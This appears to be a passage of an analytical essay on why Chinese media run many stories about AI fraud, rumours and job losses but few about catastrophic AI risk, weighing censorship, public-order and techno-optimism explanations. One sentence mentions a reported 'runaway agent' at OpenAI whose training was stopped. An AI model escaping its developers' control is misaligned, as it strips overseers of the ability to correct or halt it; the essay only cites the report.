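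The same magazine had fared worse six months earlier. In March 2020 it interviewed Ai Fen, a doctor who had shared information about the COVID-19 outbreak although her hospital had told her to keep quiet. The interview disappeared within hours, and readers kept sharing it by replacing words with emojis or reversing their order. People Magazine belongs to a state-owned publishing house and was equally critical in both articles, but the March interview blamed a public hospital for silencing a doctor, while the September article blamed two private companies.

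The case of Chen Guojiang, a rider who led an alliance of thousands of delivery workers, points to another limit. In February 2021 he published a video accusing Ele.me of withholding promised holiday bonuses. About half a million people watched it, and Ele.me apologised. A week later the police took him away, as SupChina's *In China, delivery workers struggle against a rigged system* (2021) reported, and he soon faced a charge of "picking quarrels". His complaint was much like the magazine's, and against one of the same companies, but unlike the magazine he could call on thousands of riders.

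### What the censors delete

Chen's arrest fits a well-known theory of Chinese censorship. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) claims that censors tolerate a great deal of criticism and concentrate on anything that might bring people together outside the government's control.

To test this, they had to collect posts before the censors removed them. During the first half of 2011, their software downloaded 3,674,698 posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, on 85 subjects ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. They picked 127,283 posts at random for analysis and kept checking whether they were still online. The censors deleted about 13% of all posts, mostly within a day.

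The researchers then looked for sudden bursts of discussion. They found 87, identified the event behind each one, and compared the share of posts on the subject that censors deleted during the burst with the share they deleted at other times. The share rose by an average of 27 percentage points during bursts about events that involved protests or crowds, or people known for organising them. It fell by an average of 1 point during bursts about government policy and 4 points during bursts about other news.

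On a given topic, the censors removed posts that supported the state about as often as posts that attacked it. They removed about 80% of the posts in three cases that involved collective action, including Ai Weiwei's arrest and a series of protests in Inner Mongolia, but only about 10% of those on the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices. One post they left up called a city government shameless and greedy, and accused all its officials of keeping mistresses. But the censors did target posts about a false rumour that iodised salt protects people from radiation, which had led to panic buying in Zhejiang province after the Fukushima nuclear accident. They also deleted pornography and criticism of themselves.

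This research, which people often cite to explain why Chinese media may expose some problems and not others, gives the wrong prediction for AI. If censors cared only about collective action, stories about unemployment should be risky and stories about extinction fairly safe, unless the latter caused a panic like the one over salt. An essay on how superintelligence might kill everyone doesn't attack a named official or call for protests, and lost jobs are far more likely to bring crowds together. Reported strikes by food delivery riders rose from ten in 2017 to at least 45 in 2019, according to China Labour Bulletin figures cited by Chuang.

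Officials are nervous about jobs. Semafor's *China tries to balances AI push with job displacement fears* cites an observer who thinks the government is worried about public anxiety. Yet in 2026 the official trade union newspaper, Workers' Daily, warned that 70 million jobs face displacement and urged regulators to protect workers and supervise algorithms (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections*).

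Job loss may remain a permissible subject partly because officials can blame it on employers. In December 2025, arbitrators in Beijing ordered a technology company to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000) to an employee whose position it had eliminated because of AI, reasoning that the company had adopted the technology voluntarily. A few months earlier, the State Council had announced that it wanted AI almost everywhere by 2030. A ruling like this lets a newspaper write about somebody who lost a job to AI, blame the company and show the state putting things right.

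There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the theory, although a second study by the same team also concluded that the government fears collective action rather than criticism, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*. The paper warns that its method misses self-censorship and posts that software blocks before publication. It covers blogs and forums, where ordinary people write, and the rules for licensed news outlets may well be stricter. The data also come from 2011, the year before Xi Jinping took power, when censors did most of their work by hand. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a move from large numbers of human reviewers to AI. Software makes it easier to remove mere criticism as well, though that doesn't prove that the censors' aims have changed.

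A rival theory fits the explanation from political safety better. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a later study of media censorship, contrasts King and colleagues with Tai, who argued in 2014 that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens the regime's legitimacy. Tai's theory fits the Ai Fen interview, which did not call for protest but cast doubt on the official handling of an epidemic. It would also apply to a report that a technology the leadership favours could end in disaster, at least if the report linked the disaster to the leadership. Neither theory shows whether Chinese censors see extinction warnings that way.

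### Control and consent

Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, makes the most forceful recent case that politics keeps the Chinese debate about AI quiet. She starts from a survey in 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 69% of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. Wang argues that the debate is quiet because the state censors objections to its plans and has dismantled the organisations that might express them, rather than because people are content.

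Her evidence on censorship includes deleted articles. Some were appeals to the government to allow foreign AI tools, or pieces about whether China was becoming an "AI island", cut off from the rest of the world. Others were warnings that widespread use of AI would lower the quality of creative work. None of these sounds like a call to protest, so their deletion is hard to explain if censors care only about collective action.

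She also describes the case of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University. In 2019 Lao criticised the use of facial recognition in Beijing's subway. More recently she warned that a proposed national system of online identification, together with big data surveillance, would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media attacked her. Lao got into serious trouble for writing about everyday harm because the culprit was the state. The case therefore undermines any simple rule that everyday harm is a safer subject than catastrophe.

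The lack of independent groups may matter even more than deletion. In the United States, digital rights organisations, unions and parents' groups campaign and sue over AI. Wang writes that since 2012 the Chinese government has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. People can still complain online about fraud, bad products or lost jobs, but nobody can combine these complaints into a campaign against both the companies and the state.

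Politics could reduce coverage of catastrophic AI risk even if no editor avoids the subject, by silencing the people who would otherwise give warnings to the press. An American reporter who wants a quote about extinction can call a campaign group, a former employee of an AI company or sometimes the head of one. Chinese founders are more careful. Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, routinely tells interviewers that he builds humanoid robots because it makes money. Chinese entrepreneurs know that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for years after he criticised financial regulation.

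There are exceptions to this silence, though. At the state-backed World Internet Conference in November 2025, a spokesperson for DeepSeek, China's most famous AI company, predicted that AI would free humans from work entirely and that this would "shake society to its core". He asked AI companies to tell the public which jobs would go first. Most Chinese founders wouldn't risk such an alarming message, but it was still about jobs rather than catastrophic risk.

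Wang gives good reasons to distrust the apparent agreement, but she doesn't show that people disagree. Some of the 69% may have answered cautiously or read mostly good news about AI, while others presumably find AI useful. She also doesn't cite any article about extinction that censors removed. She accepts that concerns about scams and job losses can appear in public, especially when writers frame them as responsible governance, which closely matches what Ji and colleagues found in their sample.

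### No known order against extinction stories

No directive telling editors to avoid human extinction or loss of control over AI seems to have leaked. China Digital Times, an independent news site in the United States, has published hundreds of leaked directives since 2010, according to VOA (2021). They can be very specific and cover even ordinary subjects. Editors received the instruction "Please do not hype further" about street vendors.

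At least one of these directives concerned AI. In May 2017 Google's program AlphaGo played a match in China against Ke Jie, the world's best player of the board game Go. An order quoted in International Business Times' *Why did China censor DeepMind AlphaGo's match against 19-year-old world Go champion* told websites not to stream the match and to withdraw any stream they had announced. *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017) reports that the ban extended to live text commentary, although Chinese media had been free to write about the match beforehand. The published wording of the order doesn't mention the dangers of AI.

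Finding no leaked ban on covering catastrophic AI risk doesn't show that there isn't one, because censorship directives leak only irregularly. Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* counted 341 leaked directives in 2013–14 and reported a sharp decline by 2017. Some material still leaks. Insiders gave the Australian broadcaster ABC more than 230 pages of platforms' censorship instructions about the Tiananmen massacre, as RNZ (2025) reported, and China Digital Times has released 718 directives to the video platform LeTV, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026). But the LeTV directives date from 2017 to 2020, before warnings about extinction were regular news. If someone thinks a secret ban is as likely as not, and that such a ban would have a 30% chance of leaking, finding no leak should lower their estimate only from 50% to about 41%.

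The summaries of Western essays on superintelligence that Duff collected are much stronger evidence that there is no ban. Chinese writers also comment on such ideas. In *2026*, a post on his blog of translations from Chinese, Cowhig (2026) points readers to a Chinese scholar's reflections on people in Silicon Valley who half welcome an AI doomsday. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that in September 2026 the government openly dismissed the American warnings as "fearmongering". Officials don't normally argue in public with an idea that the public isn't supposed to know about. Their rebuttal may still make editors more careful, because printing such a warning without comment now means departing from a stated official position.

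Defenders of the explanation can correctly reply that self-censorship leaves no directive behind. But if a missing directive is taken as a sign of self-censorship, and a published one would have been taken as a sign of censorship, nothing found in the archives could count against the explanation. It needs some other prediction that could turn out to be false.

If political safety explains the coverage, the outlets with most to lose should be the most cautious. Central party media published almost nothing about the essays Duff studied, which fits this prediction, but they may simply have lacked interest. The cuts that some outlets made to the essays are more informative, because editors removed passages about China and kept the warnings about powerful AI. The sensitive subject there was therefore China's part in the danger. Political safety can explain why Chinese readers seldom see stories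 about catastrophes caused by Chinese actors, but it explains less well why they don't see more about catastrophes caused by American actors.

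## The explanation from public order: police and regulators supply the stories

Many of the stories about AI fraud and rumours in Chinese media come from the authorities. Self-censorship could explain why some other AI stories are missing, but not where these come from. After police solve a fraud or trace a rumour, they publish a notice, which local media reprint with advice for readers. Later, a ministry or the CAC presents many such cases together as a national problem. According to the explanation from public order, the authorities supply these stories because doing so helps with stability maintenance (维稳, weiwen), the party-state's effort to prevent unrest, panic and organised protest. A warning about human extinction doesn't help with that and might make it harder.

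### A phone call in Minhou

In the early summer of 2026, an elderly woman in Minhou, a county near Fuzhou, answered a call from someone who sounded exactly like her grandson. He said that the police were investigating him, that he would lose his job if his employer found out, and that 60,000 yuan would settle the matter. She took a first instalment of 20,000 yuan in cash to the bank. An anti-fraud platform had alerted the local police station, and an officer, Zhu Kai, found her at the bank, calmed her down and helped her reach her family. Her grandson was fine and had not made the call.

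The story came out on 1 July in 福州新闻网's *孙子来电竟是AI？闽侯公安火速拆穿骗局* (2026), whose headline praised the Minhou police for exposing the scam so quickly. The byline named a reporter and two 通讯员, or contributing correspondents. Contributing correspondents usually work for the organisation they write about, so these two were probably police publicity staff. On 10 July Xinhua's Fujian channel carried 福州日报's *“外孙”来电竟是AI模拟* (2026), a version by the same three people. It ended with police advice to call relatives back on their usual number, listen for stilted speech, and avoid casually posting voice recordings online. Two days later 福州晚报, the city's evening paper, told the story again in *骗子装外孙 老人差点上当* (2026), with different reporters and another contributing correspondent.

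The failed fraud had produced three articles in twelve days. The later two mention no arrest, and their only evidence that the caller used AI is Zhu's explanation to the victim. Zhu may well have been right, but swindlers were impersonating grandchildren on the phone long before voice cloning, and an imperfect imitation can fool a frightened grandmother. The Fuzhou papers show the police only as rescuers, whereas a different reporter might have asked why the victim found it so believable that 60,000 yuan would end a police investigation.

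The fake grandson was already a national theme by then. ECNS's *Grandparents top AI swindlers' list* (2026), a feature from April, describes the case of a man surnamed Wu, who used a cloned voice to collect 60,000 yuan from three elderly people in Huangshi, Hubei province. The police arrested him, and in November 2025 a district court sentenced him to two years and one month in prison. The case then drew the attention of the Supreme People's Court, where a senior official called such scams "alarmingly frequent". In June, Half Moon Talk, which Xinhua runs on behalf of the Central Propaganda Department, published its own article, *“孙子”成了数字人，视频里哭碎心* (2026). The Minhou police and the Fuzhou editors could therefore easily recognise the old woman's phone call as news. National coverage draws on local police notices, and officers also learn from that coverage which of their cases are worth a notice.

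At a State Council press conference on 24 July, Jiang Guoli, the head of the public security ministry's criminal investigation bureau, listed three main kinds of AI crime: using forged identities to break into the systems of government bodies and companies, posing as acquaintances or authority figures to defraud people, and generating online rumours. He said the police had handled more than 170 cases of AI-generated rumours and punished more than 190 people in the first half of 2026. 新京报's *如何应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪？* (2026) reported this at 12:15, and 科技日报 followed at 16:54 in much the same words. By 3:39 the next morning, the self-media account 城市好物志 had published it on Sina as *公安部回应新型技术犯罪* (2026).

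More than 170 rumour cases in six months is almost one a day, and no office in China issues reports on loss of control over AI nearly that often.

### How AI gets into the headline

The police handle far more fraud cases than any newspaper could report. They solved 258,000 telecom and online fraud cases in 2025, or about 700 a day, according to the ministry's figure in AIX财经's *我被AI诈骗盯上了* (2026). The lawyer Meng Bo mentioned about 300 solved face-swap frauds. Even if these had all happened in one year, they would make up only about 0.1% of such a total. Voice cloning and other uses of AI would raise the share, but the police and the media still seem to be selecting AI cases from a much larger number of frauds.

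In some of these cases, AI played only a small part. 温州晚报's *用AI造虚假凭证骗取女友资金* (2026) describes a man in Wenzhou who took more than 300,000 yuan from his girlfriend for a fake investment scheme. He used AI to forge bank messages and screenshots of his balance, but he could have made them with an ordinary image editor. In nearby Yueqing, the police caught 30 people whose AI system could make more than 200,000 phone calls a day, but human operators took over once somebody showed interest in a loan. The story spread from the local police to China Central Television and then to the technology site IT之家, which published it as *央视起底网贷诈骗新套路* (2026). A Shanghai case about an "AI-generated girlfriend" spread the same way. IT之家's *央视揭秘“AI 生成女友”网恋诈骗流水线，15 人被骗 180 余万元* reports that the gang retouched the girlfriend's photos with AI but hired people to chat with the victims.

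Media can also reuse a good case years later. In June 2026, 都市频道's *AI克隆声音样貌10分钟骗走430万* (2026) warned of a recent kind of scam in Fujian province and mentioned a victim who had lost 4.3 million yuan in ten minutes. The post gives no name or date, but the sum and the province match the case of Guo, a Fuzhou businessman, which the Baotou police announced in 2023. If he is the victim, the post leaves out that the police had blocked most of the money.

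Even coverage of disputes unrelated to fraud can end in police advice. In November 2026, people on Weibo were discussing "face blending" after an AI video series appeared to borrow the looks of 17 actors from a classic television drama without permission. 第一帮帮团's *视频通话里的熟人可能是AI生成！* (2026) began with this dispute, then warned readers about anonymous swindlers faking relatives on video calls, although the actors' complaint was against whoever made the series.

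### Campaigns and labels

The CAC supplies the media with stories about rumours and fake content, as the ministry's press conference did for fraud, but on a much larger scale. On 30 April 2025 it launched a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI (Wininger, *China Launches Special Campaign*). The first phase covered AI tools and the detection of AI-generated content, and the second covered rumours and other false information. Each phase gave the media something to report, from its launch to the official figures at its end. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) reported the national results of the first phase, and TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) had already reported Shanghai's.

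In September 2025, new rules requiring labels on AI-generated content took effect, which gave the CAC another kind of violation to count. In February 2026 it announced penalties for accounts that had published such content without a label (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content*, 2026). Two months later it began another campaign, lasting four months, against AI disinformation and low-grade "digital swill" (Xinhua, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*, 2026). 中国网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) gives the campaign's results up to September.

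| Announcement | Items removed | Accounts punished | Also dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, June 2025 | over 820,000 | over 1,400 | about 2,700 AI agents |
| Whole country, June 2025 | over 960,000 | nearly 3,700 | over 3,500 AI products |
| Missing labels, February 2026 | over 543,000 | 13,421 | – |
| Whole country, September 2026 | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 | over 2,400 sites and apps |

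These figures measure official activity better than they measure harm. In 2025 Shanghai alone seems to have accounted for 85% of the items removed nationwide. Some large platforms have their headquarters there, but the city and the national regulator may also have counted items differently. The rise from under a million items to 5.61 million could mean that there was more bad content, that the CAC looked harder, or that it widened its definition, but newspapers can report the rise whatever the cause.

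The September 2026 notice also shows that the CAC mainly blames small accounts. It lists seven types of offence and illustrates most of them with such accounts, whose names it partly blanks out. These accounts had posted fake disaster scenes, impersonated celebrities, or used AI to rewrite classics such as *Journey to the West*. It describes the big platforms as helpers that had improved their detection systems and published 46 announcements of their own. Only the last type of offence concerns AI products themselves, and the problem was pornographic and other harmful content.

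### Why fraud and rumour suit stability maintenance

A fraud case gives the police a victim to help and a culprit to pursue, and an arrest gives them a figure to report at the next press conference. Anti-fraud measures also make the state look useful. Jiang described how the police use big data to watch for suspicious patterns, such as frequent video calls from strangers, and said that the national anti-fraud app can check whether a video is AI-generated. People might object to the police monitoring calls on that scale in another setting, but in Minhou an alert protected an old woman's savings.

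Rumours are even more central to stability maintenance, because they can mobilise crowds. In July 2026, police detained four people and penalised 23 others for AI-generated content about floods and other disasters, which had caused panic and disrupted emergency work in several provinces (OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation* (2026)). Rumours can also make people angry with officials. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* reports that China's top internet authority listed viral AI-generated fakes, including stories about a shocking death rate among people born in the 1980s, a ban on food delivery in Guangzhou, and a fine of 1.4 million yuan for an unlicensed fruit seller. The last two show officials treating ordinary people harshly.

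The authorities want the public to be careful but not frightened, and experts in the news often encourage this attitude. 快科技's *用AI破解銀行人臉識別！內地大學生4個月盜刷5萬 專家教1招防範*, which draws on a China Central Television report, describes a student in Changsha who used AI videos of people's faces to get past bank security checks. Experts then said there was no need to panic, because banks use several checks and people can protect themselves by not letting strangers control their phones.

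None of this proves that the police publish these notices to keep society calm. Jiang did end his remarks with a promise to protect "overall social stability" (社会大局稳定), but that is a stock phrase. Police in many countries publicise scams because warnings prevent some of them, and press coverage can help an officer's career. They may also choose these subjects because their job is to deal with crime, and a future loss of control over AI gives a county police station nobody to arrest, whatever its officers think about the danger. When Gao Jianxin, Sun Jinping, Cai Yukun and colleagues from the Beijing police wrote about the risks of AI in *人工智能犯罪与我国对策研究* (2025), they discussed how biased algorithms, data leaks and fake content could lead to new kinds of crime.

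The supply of fraud stories from police and regulators can explain why Chinese media publish so many of them, but it can't by itself explain why they publish so few about catastrophe. A website can publish both police notices and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. Public order can explain the shortage only if the authorities see warnings about extinction as a problem in themselves. Stories about lost jobs are also hard to explain this way, since they can frighten millions of people and still appear in official newspapers.

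### Could a warning about extinction count as a rumour?

Chinese officials have rules they could use against warnings of catastrophic AI risk. In September 2025 the CAC began a two-month campaign against the "malicious incitement of negative emotions", and one of its targets was "excessive rendering of pessimistic emotions", according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media. An essay predicting the end of humanity would fit that description. The China Media Project argues that such vague campaigns encourage self-censorship through fear.

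In May 2026 the CAC acted against 98,000 self-media accounts, mostly for not labelling their sources or their AI-generated content. It accused some of using negative stories to stir up negative emotions. But the examples in 聯合新聞網's *大陸9.8萬個自媒體帳號被官方處置 理由未標註來源* are staged scenes of family quarrels and discrimination against delivery riders, and none involves fear of AI.

There seems to be no public case of the Chinese police punishing anyone, or a platform removing a post, for saying that AI could wipe out humanity. The closest is probably a 2026 police campaign against false stories about cars. 0dev's *China Penalizes Individuals for Fabricating AI-Generated Car Crashes and Autonomous Driving Rumors*, a short unsigned summary and so a weak source, lists invented accidents with self-driving cars among them. These were frightening claims about an AI product, but they were also false claims about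 particular companies, which is enough to get people into trouble.

The lack of a known case is only modest evidence that such posts are safe. Platforms don't announce most of what they delete, and nobody appears to have tracked deletions of Chinese posts about extinction, as King, Pan and Roberts did for other subjects. But the police publicise punishments for rumours to deter others, so if they had made an example of someone for spreading fear about AI, people would probably have heard of it.

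Such warnings may also fall outside the legal rules on rumours. China's criminal law punishes people who invent and spread false reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters or police emergencies and thereby seriously disturb public order. A fake video of a flood clearly fits that description. The claim that AI may one day kill everyone is a prediction, so police can't disprove it by checking whether an event took place. It also gives people nothing to do, unlike the 2011 rumour that sent them rushing to the shops for salt. Chinese police can stretch a rule when they want to, so they could probably still act against such warnings, but they have little reason to.

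### Planning for a danger without alarming people

The Chinese state seems to have several reasons to warn often about loss of control over AI. It is very concerned with security, and such warnings would justify stricter rules for AI companies and could make American laboratories look reckless. Chinese authorities also do not generally hide frightening news. In the week it carried the story from Minhou, Xinhua's Fujian channel also reported that a typhoon was approaching and that the province had raised its emergency response to level three.

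Defenders of the explanation can reply that a typhoon warning is useful because people can act on it and officials can show that they are prepared. Ordinary readers can't do anything about a loss of control over AI. If the danger comes from Chinese models, the remedy is for the state to restrict companies that it also wants to succeed, and officials can work on that without telling the public to worry. Chinese policy documents do discuss loss of control, and the July press conference was a small example of officials working on model risks without describing them to the public. Jiang said that the police were monitoring large AI models for possible safety risks and studying a system of security reviews to stop people from using AI services for crime. He had explained the frauds in some detail, but he gave no example of a risk in the models themselves.

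This reply is plausible, but like the appeal to self-censorship, it makes the explanation very hard to refute, because officials count as maintaining stability whether they publicise a danger or keep quiet about it. The explanation can be tested only if it predicts which dangers they will publicise, and the obvious prediction is that they will choose dangers with a culprit and a remedy. Science and Technology Daily's report about OpenAI's runaway agent fits this, since the culprit was an American company and the remedy, stopping the training, had already been applied.

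## The explanation from development: AI is treated as national progress

Chinese officials and editors may also sincerely believe that AI is good for the country. The explanations from political safety and public order assume that someone is acting strategically, such as an editor who wants to stay out of trouble or a police force that wants a calm public, but this one doesn't. People who have watched technology make China powerful and their own families richer see AI as the next task to complete, and its harms as defects to repair along the way. Newspapers can report fraud and job losses as such defects, but the idea that completing the task could kill everyone doesn't fit easily into this view.

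### A catastrophe caused by too little technology

The usual Chinese account of technology starts in 1839, when officials destroyed opium on a beach at Humen in southern China. This led to war with Britain and to what the Chinese call the Century of Humiliation. Huawei now has a campus modelled on European towns 19 miles from that beach, according to The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists*. Chinese students learn that the late Qing empire closed itself off, missed the industrial revolution and lost to the Europeans and the Japanese. The slogan 落后就要挨打, "those who fall behind get beaten", sums up this lesson. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, traces the slogan to a remark by Stalin in 1931, which Mao adapted in 1956.

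People who accept the lesson believe that the catastrophe to fear has already happened once, and that too little technology caused it. To them, a call to slow AI down sounds like advice to make the same mistake again.

Chinese families have also experienced technological progress in their own lives. China had no high-speed railways in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of them in 2025. Many people went straight from cash to paying by phone without ever having a bank card. In remote mountain areas, smartphones brought goods and small loans that had hardly been available before, and Ynetnews argues that when people start from so little, every advance feels like a rescue. The technology writer Afra Wang describes her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock so that her children would get to school on time. Her grandmother now has a phone and regularly shops online, and delivery drones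 fly over her flat.

Wang's grandmother appears in The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026), which also gives more practical reasons for Chinese optimism about AI. Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen cities, medical chatbots save people from queuing at the hospital, and most of the leading Chinese models are free. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a business school in Shanghai, told the newspaper that people find these services useful, while dangers such as unemployment and inequality still feel remote. Extinction presumably feels even more remote to them.

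Some of the optimism comes from confidence in the state. Several parents told the New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government wouldn't permit a harmful one. National pride also plays a part. When ByteDance, the owner of Douyin, released the video generator Seedance 2.0 in early 2026, people in Hollywood feared for their jobs, while a hashtag about foreigners' high praise for it became one of the top trends on Chinese social media. But Feng Ji, who founded a leading Chinese video game developer, predicted "unprecedented challenges" for intellectual property law.

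### The plan, the targets and the front page

The government's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan wrote this faith into policy. It called for the rapid integration of AI into the economy, society and national defence to raise the country's productivity, power and competitiveness and achieve "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". These goals justify spending on AI and coordinating its spread. A commentary from the Australian think tank Lowy Institute contrasts the plan with the American AI Bill of Rights of 2022 and the European Union's AI Act, which both start from the harm AI might do to people's rights and justify limits on the technology.

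This contrast is somewhat oversimplified. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describe control and growth as competing aims of Chinese AI policy since 2017, and say the balance between them has shifted as leaders reassessed the country's technology and economy. DeepSeek's success then made leaders more confident about the technology while the economy remained weak, the first time since 2017 that technology and the economy had moved in opposite directions. If belief in development directly shaped the news, the level of alarm in Chinese coverage should have changed with this balance, but nobody seems to have checked whether it did.

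The "AI+" target of 90% penetration by 2030 made the task measurable. The plan promised "a revolutionary leap in productive ability" and more beautiful lives, but the target measures only how widely people use AI, not whether it improves their lives. Fraud may scare people away from AI, which makes the target harder to meet. Officials can get help from the police in dealing with fraud, whereas a warning that nobody can control advanced AI is an objection to the target itself.

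Official plans do acknowledge some harm. In *Mandate of AI*, Afra Wang notes that both the AI+ plan and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 address the effects of AI on work. State media also reported in January 2026 that the government would soon publish a plan for dealing with those effects. Wang argues more broadly that in Silicon Valley the industry decides what the future should be, whereas in China the state decides and the AI industry is one of its instruments. Chinese editors can therefore read in published plans what the state wants AI to be used for.

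On 17 August 2026, People's Daily presented AI solemnly on its front page, in two matching columns under a red heading about Xi Jinping's concern for the people. The layout imitated the paired couplets that Chinese families hang beside their doors. The right column was about China's help for poorer countries. The left was about AI at home, and promised AI that is "beneficial, safe, and equitable", in the China Media Project's (2026) translation. The China Media Project reads "safe" (anquan) as the party's guarantee that this fast-changing technology would not put readers in danger. An article saying that nobody yet knows how to control advanced AI would contradict that guarantee, but a police report on a fraudster would not.

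One front page can't show how the paper covers AI in general. A printed promise from the leadership is also weak evidence of what editors privately think, because they could equally have printed it out of belief, obedience or fear.

### What the polls asked

Surveys are the main evidence that ordinary people share the faith, but none of the usual figures comes from a question about catastrophe.

| Survey | Respondents | View | China | United States |
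|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | 48,340 people in 47 countries | AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69% | 35% |
| Ipsos, March–April 2025 | 23,216 adults in 30 countries | Products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks | over 85% | under 45% |
| Two elite Beijing universities, April 2024 | 1,028 students | AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | – |

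The Melbourne survey was online, and online surveys can over-represent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, repeats this caution but adds that the differences between countries remain after the researchers control for age and education.

Most readers get the Ipsos figures through the same index, but commentators report them differently. Qian gives "more than 85%" for China and less than 45% for the United States, which matches the table. Old North Whale Review's *Why the West Fears AI and China Doesn't* attributes figures of 83% and 39% to the 2026 index. But 83% was China's result in the 2024 survey, according to *Ipsos longitudinal data* (2026), a note on the previous year's index. Part of the confusion may come from a footnote in which Stanford explains that Ipsos supplied the Chinese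 data for 2025 but may not have included them in its own reports. Stanford reports that China's figure rose by nine percentage points between 2022 and 2025.

The chapter also reports that respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and that fewer than half in each country were nervous about it. In China, 78% expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide.

The students in the third survey came from Tsinghua and Peking universities. Only 7.5% of them thought that AI's harm could outweigh its benefits, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* (2024). These students don't represent the country, but some of them will presumably go on to build or regulate Chinese AI.

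In all three surveys, people weighed AI's benefits against its harms and gave a single answer. Someone who thinks AI will probably cure diseases but has a 5% chance of ending civilisation might well say that it does more good than harm, and so might someone who has never heard that AI could end civilisation.

### The last bus

Qian accepts that Chinese enthusiasm is partly real, but she thinks much of it is fear. She traces the fear to the 1990s, when the government exposed state enterprises to the market and let many shrink or close. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs in the state sector. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost theirs. These workers had also depended on their work unit for housing, medical care and childcare, and often to find a spouse. In the same years, the Pearl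 River Delta in the south boomed, and its population rose from 20 million to 43 million.

As some people got rich and others lost everything, many concluded that the losers were lazy or useless. The anthropologist Xiang Biao called the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the present opportunity will never get another. In the 1990s and early 2000s the opportunity was learning English, and crowds in stadiums screamed English phrases, hoping to become fluent. Later it was computer programming, then AI. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 retirees, office workers and housewives queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones.

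The government had warned several times that OpenClaw was a security risk, for instance because it could leak data, but Fortune (2026) reported that interest didn't fade. This fits Qian's argument, since people who merely trusted the state's guidance would presumably have waited, but it would also fit plain enthusiasm. Fortune also quotes a consultant who said that Chinese companies increasingly set internal targets for using AI, and employees who have to meet such targets aren't using it entirely by choice.

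*The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026) describes a programmer just over 20 teaching his friends to build websites and apps with AI in a living room on the edge of Hangzhou. He first had to show them how to get round OpenAI's block on users in China. The friends called themselves engineers, designers or one-person companies, and they belong to a generation with 18.9% unemployment. All ten people there would probably have told a pollster that AI was beneficial.

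People who agree that AI has "more benefits than drawbacks" may therefore be either hopeful or resigned. A shopkeeper whose sales have risen since she started using AI would agree, and so would a clerk who expects to lose his job to AI but thinks the country must have it and that he had better learn to use it. Qian mentions a survey in which 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs, so at least 44% held both views. She compares these respondents to people who call English beneficial because it stands for modern life, although they hardly use it. A better survey would ask people whether they'd prefer AI to develop more slowly if everyone else slowed down too, or whether they use it because they like it or because they're afraid not to.

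Fear of speaking openly could also raise the figures, because respondents in China can't be certain who will see their answers, and praising a technology that the leadership promotes is safe. But if only 35% of Chinese people really thought the benefits outweighed the risks, as in the United States, more than half of the others (34 out of 65 in every hundred) would have had to give a false answer to produce KPMG's figure of 69%. That is a lot for a question about technology. If a fifth of those who disagreed had hidden their opinion, the true figure would be about 61%, still far above the American one. Fear has probably inflated Chinese optimism somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

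Researchers could use a list experiment to measure pessimism about AI without any respondent revealing an opinion. They would show half of the respondents a few harmless statements, and the other half the same statements plus "AI will do China more harm than good". Everyone would report only how many statements they agreed with. The difference between the two groups' averages would give the share who agreed with the extra statement.

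Qian's history is persuasive about the north-east, but the polls cover the whole country and include many people too young to remember the layoffs. She argues that the attitude has since spread across classes and regions, which is plausible but hard to show. The Ipsos results for other countries are a bigger problem for her explanation. Southeast Asian countries such as Indonesia and Thailand are also among the most optimistic, and neither went through China's dismantling of the state work unit. Neither had China's Century of Humiliation, so the patriotic explanation has the same problem. Rapid growth from a low starting point, which these countries share with China, may be enough to explain the optimism.

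### Why faith in progress doesn't predict the imbalance

Even sincere optimism about AI doesn't by itself explain the imbalance in coverage, because people who think well of AI should be less alarmed about all of its dangers. Suppose a newspaper would otherwise publish 300 stories a year about AI fraud and lost jobs and 20 about catastrophe. If its editors are optimists and drop half of each kind, they will publish 150 and 10, and the first kind will still be 15 times as common. To change that ratio, the editors need a reason to drop stories about catastrophe more readily than the others.

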